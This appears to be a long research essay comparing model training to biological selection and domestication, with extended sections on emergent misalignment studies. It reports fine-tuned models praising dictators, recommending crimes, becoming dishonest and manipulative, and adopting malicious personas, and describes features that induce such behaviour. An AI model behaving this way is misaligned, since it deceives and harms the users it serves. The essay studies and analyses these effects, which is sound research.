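### What the loss leaves open

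Even a single objective that we knew perfectly would score outputs on particular examples, with no term for honesty or boldness. The slopes of the loss show which traits training pushes on at a given moment, but only for traits someone has measured, and they don't determine where the other traits end up.

The two-parameter network from the previous section, in which the first parameter affects both traits and the second affects only B, shows why. Let the loss be (A − 1)². Minimizing it requires the first parameter to be 1, but the second parameter, and therefore B, can have any value. Gradient descent never changes the second parameter, so B finishes at 0.6 if both parameters start at zero, and at 0 if the second starts at −0.75. The two networks have the same loss, so we could not have predicted the difference in B from the formula for the loss alone.

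The same thing can happen with 50 demonstrations of cooperative answers. One model might learn to look for arrangements that benefit everybody, and another might learn to go along with whoever is asking. If both give the demonstrations the same probability, their losses are equal, although we would expect only the second to become more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues found that their three models did become more compliant with harmful requests, which no one could have predicted from the loss on the demonstrations.

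### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Someone who calls a combination of traits adaptive for a model could mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It lowers the training loss or raises the reward | The loss gets worse when the combination is removed and nothing else changes |
| Training reinforced it | Updates during training made the combination more likely |
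| The developers intended it | Their policies, plans and instructions to graders |
| It works well in deployment | Results with real users |

In reinforcement learning, the behaviour that gets reinforced can differ from the behaviour that would lower the loss, because a model learns only from answers it has produced. A combination that would earn a very high reward gets no reinforcement if it never appears. Training can also reinforce behaviour that has no effect on the reward. The usual methods make every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, so if the correct answers in a batch happen to open with a compliment, training reinforces the compliments too, even if the grader ignores them. These accidental effects should mostly cancel over many batches, because compliments will also appear in bad answers, but they won't cancel if the model tends to be complimentary when it is right.

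In biology, an adaptive explanation is a claim about history, so reinforcement is the closest of the four meanings. But the compliments show that reinforcement is not sufficient. To count as an optimized package, a combination must have lowered the loss or raised the reward, and training must have reinforced it for that reason.

Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 the same technical question about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide between complying and refusing, and Yuan and colleagues argue that such training centres on the intent a request implies. A reward of that kind favours full answers to innocent-sounding requests and refusals of suspicious ones, so the combination is adaptive under the training reward. It works badly in deployment, because a user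 with bad intentions only has to rephrase the request. The developers intended o3 to answer some requests and refuse others, but presumably not to respond differently to requests for the same information.

The combination of behaviours changed when OpenAI changed the training. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The second version was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, while the two were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. This result is some evidence against a rigid constraint in the architecture. The comparison doesn't show which change was responsible,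 because the new method altered both the demonstrations and the reward.

### Correlational selection and its counterpart in a loss

An objective can favour two traits without favouring their combination. Biologists make this distinction with a formula. Svensson (2021), a review of correlational selection, gives the standard version, in which an individual's fitness w depends on the values z₁ and z₂ of two traits:

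w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

Here α is a constant and ε is an error. The β terms measure selection for more or less of each trait, and the two squared terms measure selection for or against intermediate values. The cross-term measures correlational selection, which is present when γ₁₂ is not zero. A small increase in the first trait changes fitness at a rate of β₁ + γ₁₁z₁ + γ₁₂z₂, so when γ₁₂ is not zero, the benefit of increasing one trait depends on the level of the other.

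The classic example is a garter snake whose skin can be striped or blotched. Some of these snakes flee predators in a straight line, and others keep reversing direction. Svensson recounts that striped snakes had higher fitness if they fled straight, and blotched snakes if they reversed. Skin pattern and escape behaviour were also genetically correlated, as the adaptive explanation predicts.

To see what the cross-term does, suppose, with invented numbers, that the four kinds of snake are equally common, and that the two well-matched kinds have a relative fitness of 1.3 and the two mismatched kinds 0.7. If we code stripes and straight flight as +1, and blotches and reversals as −1, fitness is 1 + 0.3z₁z₂, and both βs are zero. After selection, half the snakes are still striped and half still flee straight, but 65 per cent are now well matched, and the correlation between the two traits has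 risen from 0 to 0.3. Lande's equation would predict no change, because it tracks only the averages and uses only the βs.

The counterpart for a model is a loss or reward in which the slope for trait A changes with the level of trait B, so that the mixed second derivative with respect to A and B is not zero. The GPT-5 reward has this property because it multiplies helpfulness by safety. Raising an answer's helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward if its safety is 0.9, but only 0.02 if its safety is 0.2. If OpenAI had averaged the two scores, the same improvement would have added 0.05 in both cases, and a perfectly helpful but severely unsafe answer would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.

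However, the product applies to single answers, while a model's traits are averages over many. One model might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety on half of its answers, and the reverse on the other half. Another might score 1 for both on half and 0.2 for both on the rest. Each averages 0.6 on both traits, but the average reward is 0.2 for the first and 0.52 for the second. So the reward favours helpfulness and safety in the same answer. In studies of animals, this would be called a correlation within an individual. It doesn't guarantee that the two traits will be correlated across a set of fine-tuned copies.

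An imitation objective can also contain a cross-term, depending on the demonstrations. Suppose half of them are formal and cautious, and the other half are casual and blunt. A model that samples formality and caution independently, each with probability 1/2, gives the correct pair a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. A model that always pairs formal with cautious and casual with blunt, each half the time, gives the correct pair a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. Both models are formal half the time and cautious half the time, so the difference in loss comes only from how the traits are combined, as in the garter snake example.

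If every demonstration is both formal and cautious, and a model's formality and caution are determined separately, the loss is the sum of one part for formality and one for caution. The benefit of becoming more formal then doesn't depend on how cautious the model already is. Most experiments that fine-tune a model on demonstrations of a single trait are like this. Training separately reinforces any second trait in the demonstrations, so the combination is a data artifact rather than an optimized package.

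Pretraining text is full of pairings like that of formality and caution, because real authors' habits go together. A model could exploit many of these pairings at once by inferring what kind of author wrote the text. This makes pretraining a plausible place to look for cross-terms, even though nobody wrote one into the loss.

Learned rewards are harder to judge. A grader might well reward confidence in correct answers and penalize it in wrong ones, which would be a cross-term between confidence and accuracy. Biologists estimate γ₁₂ by measuring traits and fitness in many individuals and fitting the formula above. A developer could rate a few thousand answers for confidence and accuracy, then fit the same formula to the reward model's scores. This would be easier than measuring traits and fitness in snakes, but the formula can describe only a smooth surface, so it might miss abrupt changes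 in the reward.

### A known criterion: the Russian foxes

Biology also has cases in which people specified the objective in advance. The best known is an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) gives its supporters' account. Belyaev had noticed that many domesticated species share features such as floppy ears, curly tails and mottled fur, although people had domesticated them for very different purposes. He suspected that these features were all linked to tameness. In every generation, his team tested hundreds of silver foxes and bred from the tamest 10 per cent, selecting only on the tameness score.

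Within six generations some foxes licked the experimenters' hands and whined when people left. In less than a decade some had floppy ears and curly tails, and the team later reported mottled coats and shorter, rounder snouts. One proposed explanation is that selection for tameness reduced the number of migrating neural crest cells. These cells migrate through the early embryo and contribute to glands, pigment, cartilage and the bones of the face, so having fewer of them could change all of these at once. This would be pleiotropy, and a clear example of the constraint explanation.

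*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes most of this. Belyaev's 130 founding foxes came from Soviet fur farms, whose stock descended from foxes bred in eastern Canada since the late 1800s. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and their foxes were already unusually friendly.

Lord and colleagues propose three requirements for a trait that selection for tameness is supposed to have produced. It should appear, or quickly become more common, when the selection starts. It should be more common in the selected population than in the unselected one. And within the selected population, the tamer foxes should be more likely to have it. They collected the published frequencies:

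| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Present on Canadian farms before the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The frequency of floppy ears differs between the selected and unselected foxes by about six in 10,000. The differences for white spotting and curled tails are large, but Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have either trait. They also point out that the population had passed through at least three bottlenecks, each with few founders, so chance alone could have produced big differences between the two groups.

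Some of the other changes may not be separate traits. Foxes raise their tails when they are aroused, so a tail held high may be part of greeting people. A longer breeding season could follow directly from lower stress in captivity. The selection criterion is also less certain than it looks, because Belyaev was testing whether ears and coats would change, and his team could see them while scoring the foxes. An unconscious preference may have affected the scores or the choice of parents.

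Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, report one of several replies to the critique. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder objects that finding these traits in the founding foxes can't refute a domestication syndrome, because the founders were already partly domesticated. Her objection seems right. If the Canadian farms had unintentionally favoured docile animals, white spots could have spread there for the reason Belyaev proposed, but his experiment would not be the evidence for it.

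*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 comment, calls the three requirements too restrictive and argues that domestic animals share a small core of traits, but finds little evidence that pleiotropy causes them. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many comparisons between domestic and wild animals use the wrong wild animals. For instance, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic ones.

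Newer evidence is mixed. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of both farmed populations differed more from those of wild foxes than from each other, which suggests that much of the change came before 1959, though the samples were small. In contrast, *The domestication of the larynx* cites a repetition of the experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness again changed behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. However, those are the changes one would most expect to accompany tameness. Lord and colleagues report that genetic mapping in the rats found white spotting and reduced fear to be inherited separately, which is evidence against a shared cause for the coat changes and tameness.

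Gleeson and Wilson instead propose that species may evolve similar traits because they go through the same changes in selection, without any shared mechanism to link the traits. Captivity removes predators, changes the food supply, puts mothers under stress and largely ends competition for mates. So even when a breeder selects only for tameness, other things also affect which animals reproduce.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that Belyaev's stated criterion was tameness. Knowing this rules out deliberate selection for floppy ears but settles little else. The disagreement is about shared development, chance, ancestry, captivity and what the scores measured. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one trait and finds a second has to consider similar possibilities. But unlike Belyaev, who had a single population of foxes, the developer can go back to the same starting model, repeat the training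 with the examples in a different order, and find out how much of the shift was due to chance.

### Breeding or natural selection

Writers on AI disagree about whether breeding or natural selection is the better comparison for training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet people now use contraception, and conclude that optimizing hard for one outcome need not produce a creature that wants it.

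Those who prefer the comparison with breeding answer that developers choose the training text and the rewards, as breeders choose which animals to keep and how to raise them, whereas nobody chose the environments in which humans evolved. People bred dogs for their behaviour around humans, and most dogs do behave well around humans. On this view, dogs adapted to the particular settings in which they lived, so it is misleading to say that they were optimized for leaving descendants in general. A model likewise learns behaviour that suited its training examples, not a general desire for reward.

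Defenders of the natural selection comparison reply that evolution only illustrates their claim, which is that a low training loss doesn't show how the model achieves it, so its behaviour in unfamiliar situations remains uncertain. This claim is correct, as the two-parameter network shows on a small scale, but it applies equally to breeding. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a trait on purpose, from unconscious selection, in which they change a population in ways they never intended. Breeding is the better comparison for who sets the objective, but the fox dispute suggests that it offers less reassurance than the example of dogs implies.

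Both comparisons face the further objection that gradient descent has no competing population, and so doesn't depend on existing variation as breeders and predators do. Belyaev also tried to breed tame river otters from wild animals, but few reproduced in captivity and the experiment ended. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can teach a model a behaviour that it would almost never have shown before. Critics add that evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain that does its own learning, while training sets the network's parameters directly. Some conclude that researchers should drop the analogies and rely on experiments with models, which are now plentiful.

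The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning. When a model writes eight answers to a prompt and training reinforces the best of them, the answers do compete, and training can favour only what at least one of them contains. If all eight are equally blunt, rewarding tact has no effect, just as Belyaev could not have selected for tameness among equally fearful foxes. Unlike the foxes, however, the answers leave no offspring, and the update changes the single set of parameters that produced them all.

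## Trait combinations learned because they lower the loss

Two correlated traits form an optimized package if they would not have become correlated without the gain that combining them brought in training. An expensive way to test this is to shuffle the training data, so that each trait stays as common as before but the two are no longer correlated, and train a second model from scratch. Training would still have the same effect on each trait separately. If the correlation were missing from the second model, the gain from combining the traits would be the likely cause of the correlation in the first.

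Pretraining a large model twice is expensive, so most of the support for the claim that models learn trait combinations because those combinations lower the loss comes from an argument about what pretraining rewards and from experiments with fine-tuned models.

### Why predicting text rewards guessing the author

The habits of human authors are correlated. Someone who invents a source in one paragraph is more likely than average to exaggerate in the next. A model can therefore lower its loss on the second paragraph by inferring from the first what kind of person is writing, even though nobody labels the author's character. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that offers evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would say.

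A simple example shows how much a model can lower its loss by learning that two traits are correlated. Suppose half of all authors are careless and half careful, half are rude and half polite, and 80 per cent are either careless and rude or careful and polite. The correlation between carelessness and rudeness is then 0.6. A model that ignores carelessness when predicting rudeness gives it a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses carelessness gives the more likely outcome a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. This reduction of 0.19 per author would be zero if the traits were independent.

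Real authors have hundreds of correlated habits. A model can predict these habits from one estimate of the author instead of learning a separate rule for each pair, so pretraining could favour representing them jointly.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed a different set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, with no indication of who wrote them, and trained a small network to predict the text. Of the documents the network then produced, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author and 33 per cent with a B author, so it had not simply blended the two. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state early in a document identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas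 set the network's starting state to the average for A documents, it produced A-type documents 89 per cent of the time.

The encyclopedia is a very favourable case, because the beliefs of its A and B authors never mix. Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, in which other researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. This shows that a network can learn a single attitude of an author without labels, but it doesn't test whether a network can learn a combination of attitudes.

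*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors with common features into personas, and can then predict how such an author would behave in contexts that never appeared in training. If so, changing the persona would change many behaviours together, including some that no training example contained.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit Andreas and several others with the underlying idea.

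The forum copy of *The persona selection model* includes a more formal statement, in which a pretrained model has a probability distribution over possible personas for the Assistant. Each training example is evidence that raises the probability of personas likely to have given that answer and lowers the probability of those that would not have. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can bring out different personas.

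Under this account, training on one narrow behaviour could make others more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful assistant would slip an undisclosed security flaw into its code one time in ten, and a malicious one nine times in ten. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona over the helpful one by nine, so four examples raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 6.6 to 1. The malicious persona would also give harmful advice about money and medicine, so that advice becomes more likely too. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security course, both personas would supply it equally often, and the examples would not change the odds.

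Marks and colleagues give three reasons why later training would reuse personas rather than build new behaviour from scratch. First, simulated characters already pursue many goals in many situations. Second, developers mostly train assistants to do what a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. Third, gradient descent probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates.

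Even so, they think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence, and they leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. In one of their tests, a user's message promises a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the test, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected how the model completed the user's message, even though the Assistant was not supposed to be writing it.

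The account also suggests that examples in a prompt should shift traits in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples. This fits poorly with Hunter and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of shift had a correlation of 0.16 in one chat model.

### Emergent misalignment and the framing control

The best-known evidence for persona selection is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

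A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6 per cent is the fairer figure. Since most answers were not misaligned, if fine-tuning selected a malicious persona, it did so only part of the time.

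Betley's team then repeated the training with the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Because the code was the same in both cases, this counts against the simplest shared-parameter explanation, in which the parameters that produce flawed code also happen to produce malice. It doesn't rule out every such explanation. Changing the request also changes the gradient, and the parameters shared between coding and other subjects might be the ones that represent who is writing.

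In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Every incorrect set produced broad misalignment, and correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

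Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. In fine-tuning, the example answers might carry traces of the malicious or careless model that wrote them. A reward is a single number and conveys much less, so they think this result suggests that training had drawn on something the model already represented. Some of the rewarded models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

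To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose average activation rose most after training on bad advice, then added each to the original model's activations. Ten had strong effects on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Marks and colleagues note that in pretraining text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

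### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the features might describe the misalignment without having caused it. Nadaf tried to isolate the relevant part of a model before the training that causes misalignment.

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about who is writing, and fine-tuning revises the model's representation of the author, which it uses on every subject. On the accumulation account, gradient descent changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of these also control unrelated behaviour. Nadaf argues that the accounts differ on whether the connection exists before fine-tuning, whether misalignment can still form without one particular part of the model's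 activations, and whether spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increases misalignment.

The experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already trained as an assistant. The model processed each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so any difference in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to calculate four directions for each of four subjects in a 5,120-dimensional space. Each set of four directions defines a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513, on a scale where random ones would score about 0.0008.

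Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from the activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal; 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
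| Adding the subspace to the original model | up to 45.4% | None when adding a random vector of the same size |
| Removing the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

In the last row, removing the subspace from the weight gradient prevented the parameters that write into the activations from changing along those directions. Misalignment formed anyway, so fine-tuning must be able to produce it through other parameter changes. Nadaf concludes that the model uses the subspace to express the persona, while the changes that install the persona are elsewhere. The comparison with the activation experiments is imperfect because these runs trained only two kinds of parameter matrix instead of seven.

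When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. The subspace seems necessary for the disposition to form, but a trained model may have other ways of expressing it.

The evidence for Nadaf's last prediction is weaker. One test measured the probability the model assigned to a set of misaligned answers. Training on bad data spread over four subjects raised this measure by 128 units. A harmless mixture with the same spread raised it by 115, as did combining the changes from four single-subject runs without further training. The extra 13 units fit the inference account, but the other 115 look like a general effect of fine-tuning, since harmless data caused them too. When a grading model scored written answers instead, spreading the bad data over four subjects did not reliably produce more misalignment than using one.

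A more serious limit is that removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the training examples taught. The model's score for giving the narrow bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. If the model never learned to give bad medical advice, we wouldn't expect bad advice to spread to other subjects. Nadaf points out that the narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment grades, so they could hardly have moved independently. The intervention might have removed a malicious persona or the ability to portray any bad character.

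Nadaf also failed to reproduce the framing control in graded answers. Models trained on insecure code were expected to give misaligned answers more often than models trained on the educational version, but they did so less often (1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent). The expected difference appeared only in the gradients. In 69 per cent of prompt groups, the first training step on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on educational code did. But the difference was small, and a step on ordinary friendly chat raised that probability more than a step on insecure code did.

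Even without these problems, the results would not identify an optimized package. Nadaf treats a connection that exists before fine-tuning as evidence for inference, but the trait kernel K also exists before fine-tuning. Two traits could overlap in K because the combination lowered the pretraining loss, or because a network with limited room stored their features close together. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because that requires knowing where the subspace came from, and Nadaf extracted it after assistant training.

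### Whether pretraining supplies the personas

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin in a different model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that separates text showing a trait from text showing its opposite. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from 17 of these copies.

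Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The representations may have formed earlier, but until then the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work. The early vectors also worked on the finished assistant. For example, adding an early "evil" vector to its activations made its answers more evil. The earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, though, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical.

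This fits the claim that assistant training selects from personas that pretraining has already supplied. It is less informative about combinations of traits, because each vector represents one trait and the traits emerged at different times. The evil vector's effect reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In this argument, a persona is a combination of traits, so evidence for it would have to show that the traits became linked because authors combine them.

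Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open models that could cause misalignment, as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-4o. In one model, adding a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 such features. The top pages often featured villains, domination and manipulation, or in some cases just a sarcastic or mocking tone. These traits occur together in authors and fictional characters.

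Further training on such text did not make models misaligned, although one might expect it to if the text gave rise to the features. Vetter and colleagues turned the top human-written pages into answers, paired them with suitable questions and fine-tuned three models on the result. At most 4.6 per cent of a model's answers were misaligned, and that model had also become incoherent in about a third of its answers. When they instead had another model write new questions and answers based on the same pages, up to 10.8 per cent of answers were misaligned and the models stayed much more coherent. Pairs based on random pages had a smaller effect, so the content mattered as well as the format.

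Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of the assistant rather than creating a new one. If so, an assistant's answer in a villain's manner gives the model evidence about the assistant, while a web page about a villain only gives it more text about villains. Their experiment cannot rule out that model-written text is special in some other way. Ranking pages also cannot show that those pages created the features, particularly because the million pages were a stand-in for pretraining data that the developers have not published.

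The decisive experiment would change the pretraining text. Nadaf proposes what is essentially the shuffling test for an optimized package, which is to break up the correlations between authors' traits across subjects. Without those correlations, a model would have little reason to learn a shared representation of the author.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

The training examples need not be harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

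They measured what they call the model's belief in an answer by comparing the probability it gave that answer with the probability it gave the correct one. The lower the original model's belief in the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley's questions in all four subjects. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. After training, the model wrote the kind of wrong answers it had learned, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the correct answers a higher probability.

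The inference account would predict this. An author who gives a slightly wrong sum has probably made a mistake, while one who confidently gives an absurd answer is lying or joking. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's disbelief from the effect of the answers' absurdity, since the two increase together.

In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on the same false claims presented in two ways. They chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly favoured, and wrote two sets of training examples for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had it describe a world where that outcome had happened, along with the consequences. They removed the instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. For 11 of the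 12 events, training on the coherent descriptions caused less misalignment than training on the bare assertions. Among models trained on the assertions, those whose activations still favoured the true outcome were the most misaligned.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this inconsistency between what a model states and what it represents as true. The persona account offers a similar explanation, since an author who asserts something they know to be false is dishonest, whereas one who believes it is only mistaken. But the evidence from persona vectors is mixed. In the first experiment, training on the very wrong answers increased dishonesty, overconfidence and ruthless manipulation more than the other five traits tested. In the second, all eight persona vectors gave similar readings for the two sets of training examples, even though one set caused more misalignment.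 The wording of the two sets also differed enough for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart, so belief may not be the only difference between them.

### Whether the package still brings a gain

Even if pretraining linked misconduct on one subject to misconduct on others because the combination improved prediction, that wouldn't show that the combination also lowers the loss in the fine-tuning where we observe it. When a developer fine-tunes a model on insecure code, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the code in the examples, so praising dictators neither raises nor lowers it. "Optimized" may therefore describe why the model first learned the combination, but not why it appears after fine-tuning.

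During fine-tuning, broad misalignment of this kind is a side effect of shared parameters. Training changes one trait, and the change spreads to others through K. Similarly, the fishing spider's juvenile voracity persists into adulthood. If the biologists who study it are right, an adaptive explanation is correct for the juvenile's voracity and a constraint explanation for the adult's.

If misconduct outside a narrow training task does not lower the loss, a model should be able to learn the task without it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code and saving copies during training. Only two of the 12, both very large, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. With GPT-4o, where they could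 not save copies, they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of performance on the task.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned early, so no saved copy had learned most of the task and stayed aligned. This may be partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which overlap with the subject of the training. Truthfulness, which is further from that subject, usually declined late, and the decline was avoidable in four of six cases.

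Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a tighter connection between how often fine-tuned models showed a persona in the subject they were trained on and how often they showed it in other subjects. Across learning rates, training lengths, model sizes and model families, the two rates fell close to a single line. Shorter training mostly moved a model back along that line, so it reduced the persona's spread to other subjects mainly by weakening what the model had learned.

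The apparent conflict between this result and Schreiber and Goldstein's may arise because the line is straight only on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages close to 0 and 100. For example, on an invented line where a rate of 50 per cent in the trained subject goes with 0.6 per cent elsewhere, 90 per cent goes with 11 per cent, and 99 per cent with 43 per cent. Most of the spillover would then appear after the model had nearly mastered the task, even though the two rates followed the same line throughout. A test for statistically significant misalignment would miss the early part of the rise. This may not be the whole explanation, since Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between progress on the coding task and general misalignment.

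Mukherjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the later layers of a network, the ones closest to its output, preserved most of the learning in the trained subject and reduced the spillover into unsafe behaviour. This suggests that the link between the two is not fixed and depends on which parameters training can change.

The best reply to the objection is that the broad change might help fine-tuning indirectly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Anna Soligo and others argue that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer than the narrow one. If changing the persona is the quickest way to make insecure code more probable, then gradient descent favours that change in fine-tuning. But the loss falls because of the effect on code, and misconduct on other subjects is a side effect. The combination therefore still fails the test for an optimized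 package at this stage, because having the traits together does not itself lower the loss.

A more direct check would be to remove the broad misconduct, keep the narrow behaviour, and see whether the fine-tuning loss rises. Schreiber and Goldstein's slower training of GPT-4o comes closest to this. Performance on the task fell only slightly, which suggests that the misconduct contributed little to it. Nadaf's intervention can't test this because it also removed the narrow behaviour.

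## Side effects of shared parameters

Praising dictators doesn't help a model reproduce insecure code, so the fine-tuning loss can't explain why the two behaviours appear together, but shared parameters might. A correlated shift in two traits is a side effect of shared parameters if giving each trait its own parameters would remove the correlation, with the data and objective unchanged.

We can apply this test to the two-parameter network used earlier. The training data pushed A by 1 and B by 0.3, and B rose by 0.9. Suppose we rebuild the network so that the first parameter raises only A and the second raises only B, each at a rate of 1. The same pushes now raise B by 0.3. Shared parameters therefore accounted for 0.6 of the original 0.9 rise, and the data's push on B accounted for the other 0.3.

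Nobody can rebuild a large language model in this way. Researchers instead block a few features, swap components between models or change the training schedule, then check whether the traits still occur together. How to interpret the results depends on the kind of constraint being tested.

### A hard limit, a cost or a path

Under the strictest constraint, no setting of the parameters gives one trait without the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress twelve numbers into fewer and then reconstruct them. The twelve were correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year, so each rose and fell with its neighbours. If such a network has only two hidden numbers and a purely linear output, all its reconstructions lie in a plane, and the values of two neighbouring outputs determine the other ten, so no training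 could make it raise one output alone. With twelve hidden numbers, this constraint disappears, and the networks learned to store each number separately.

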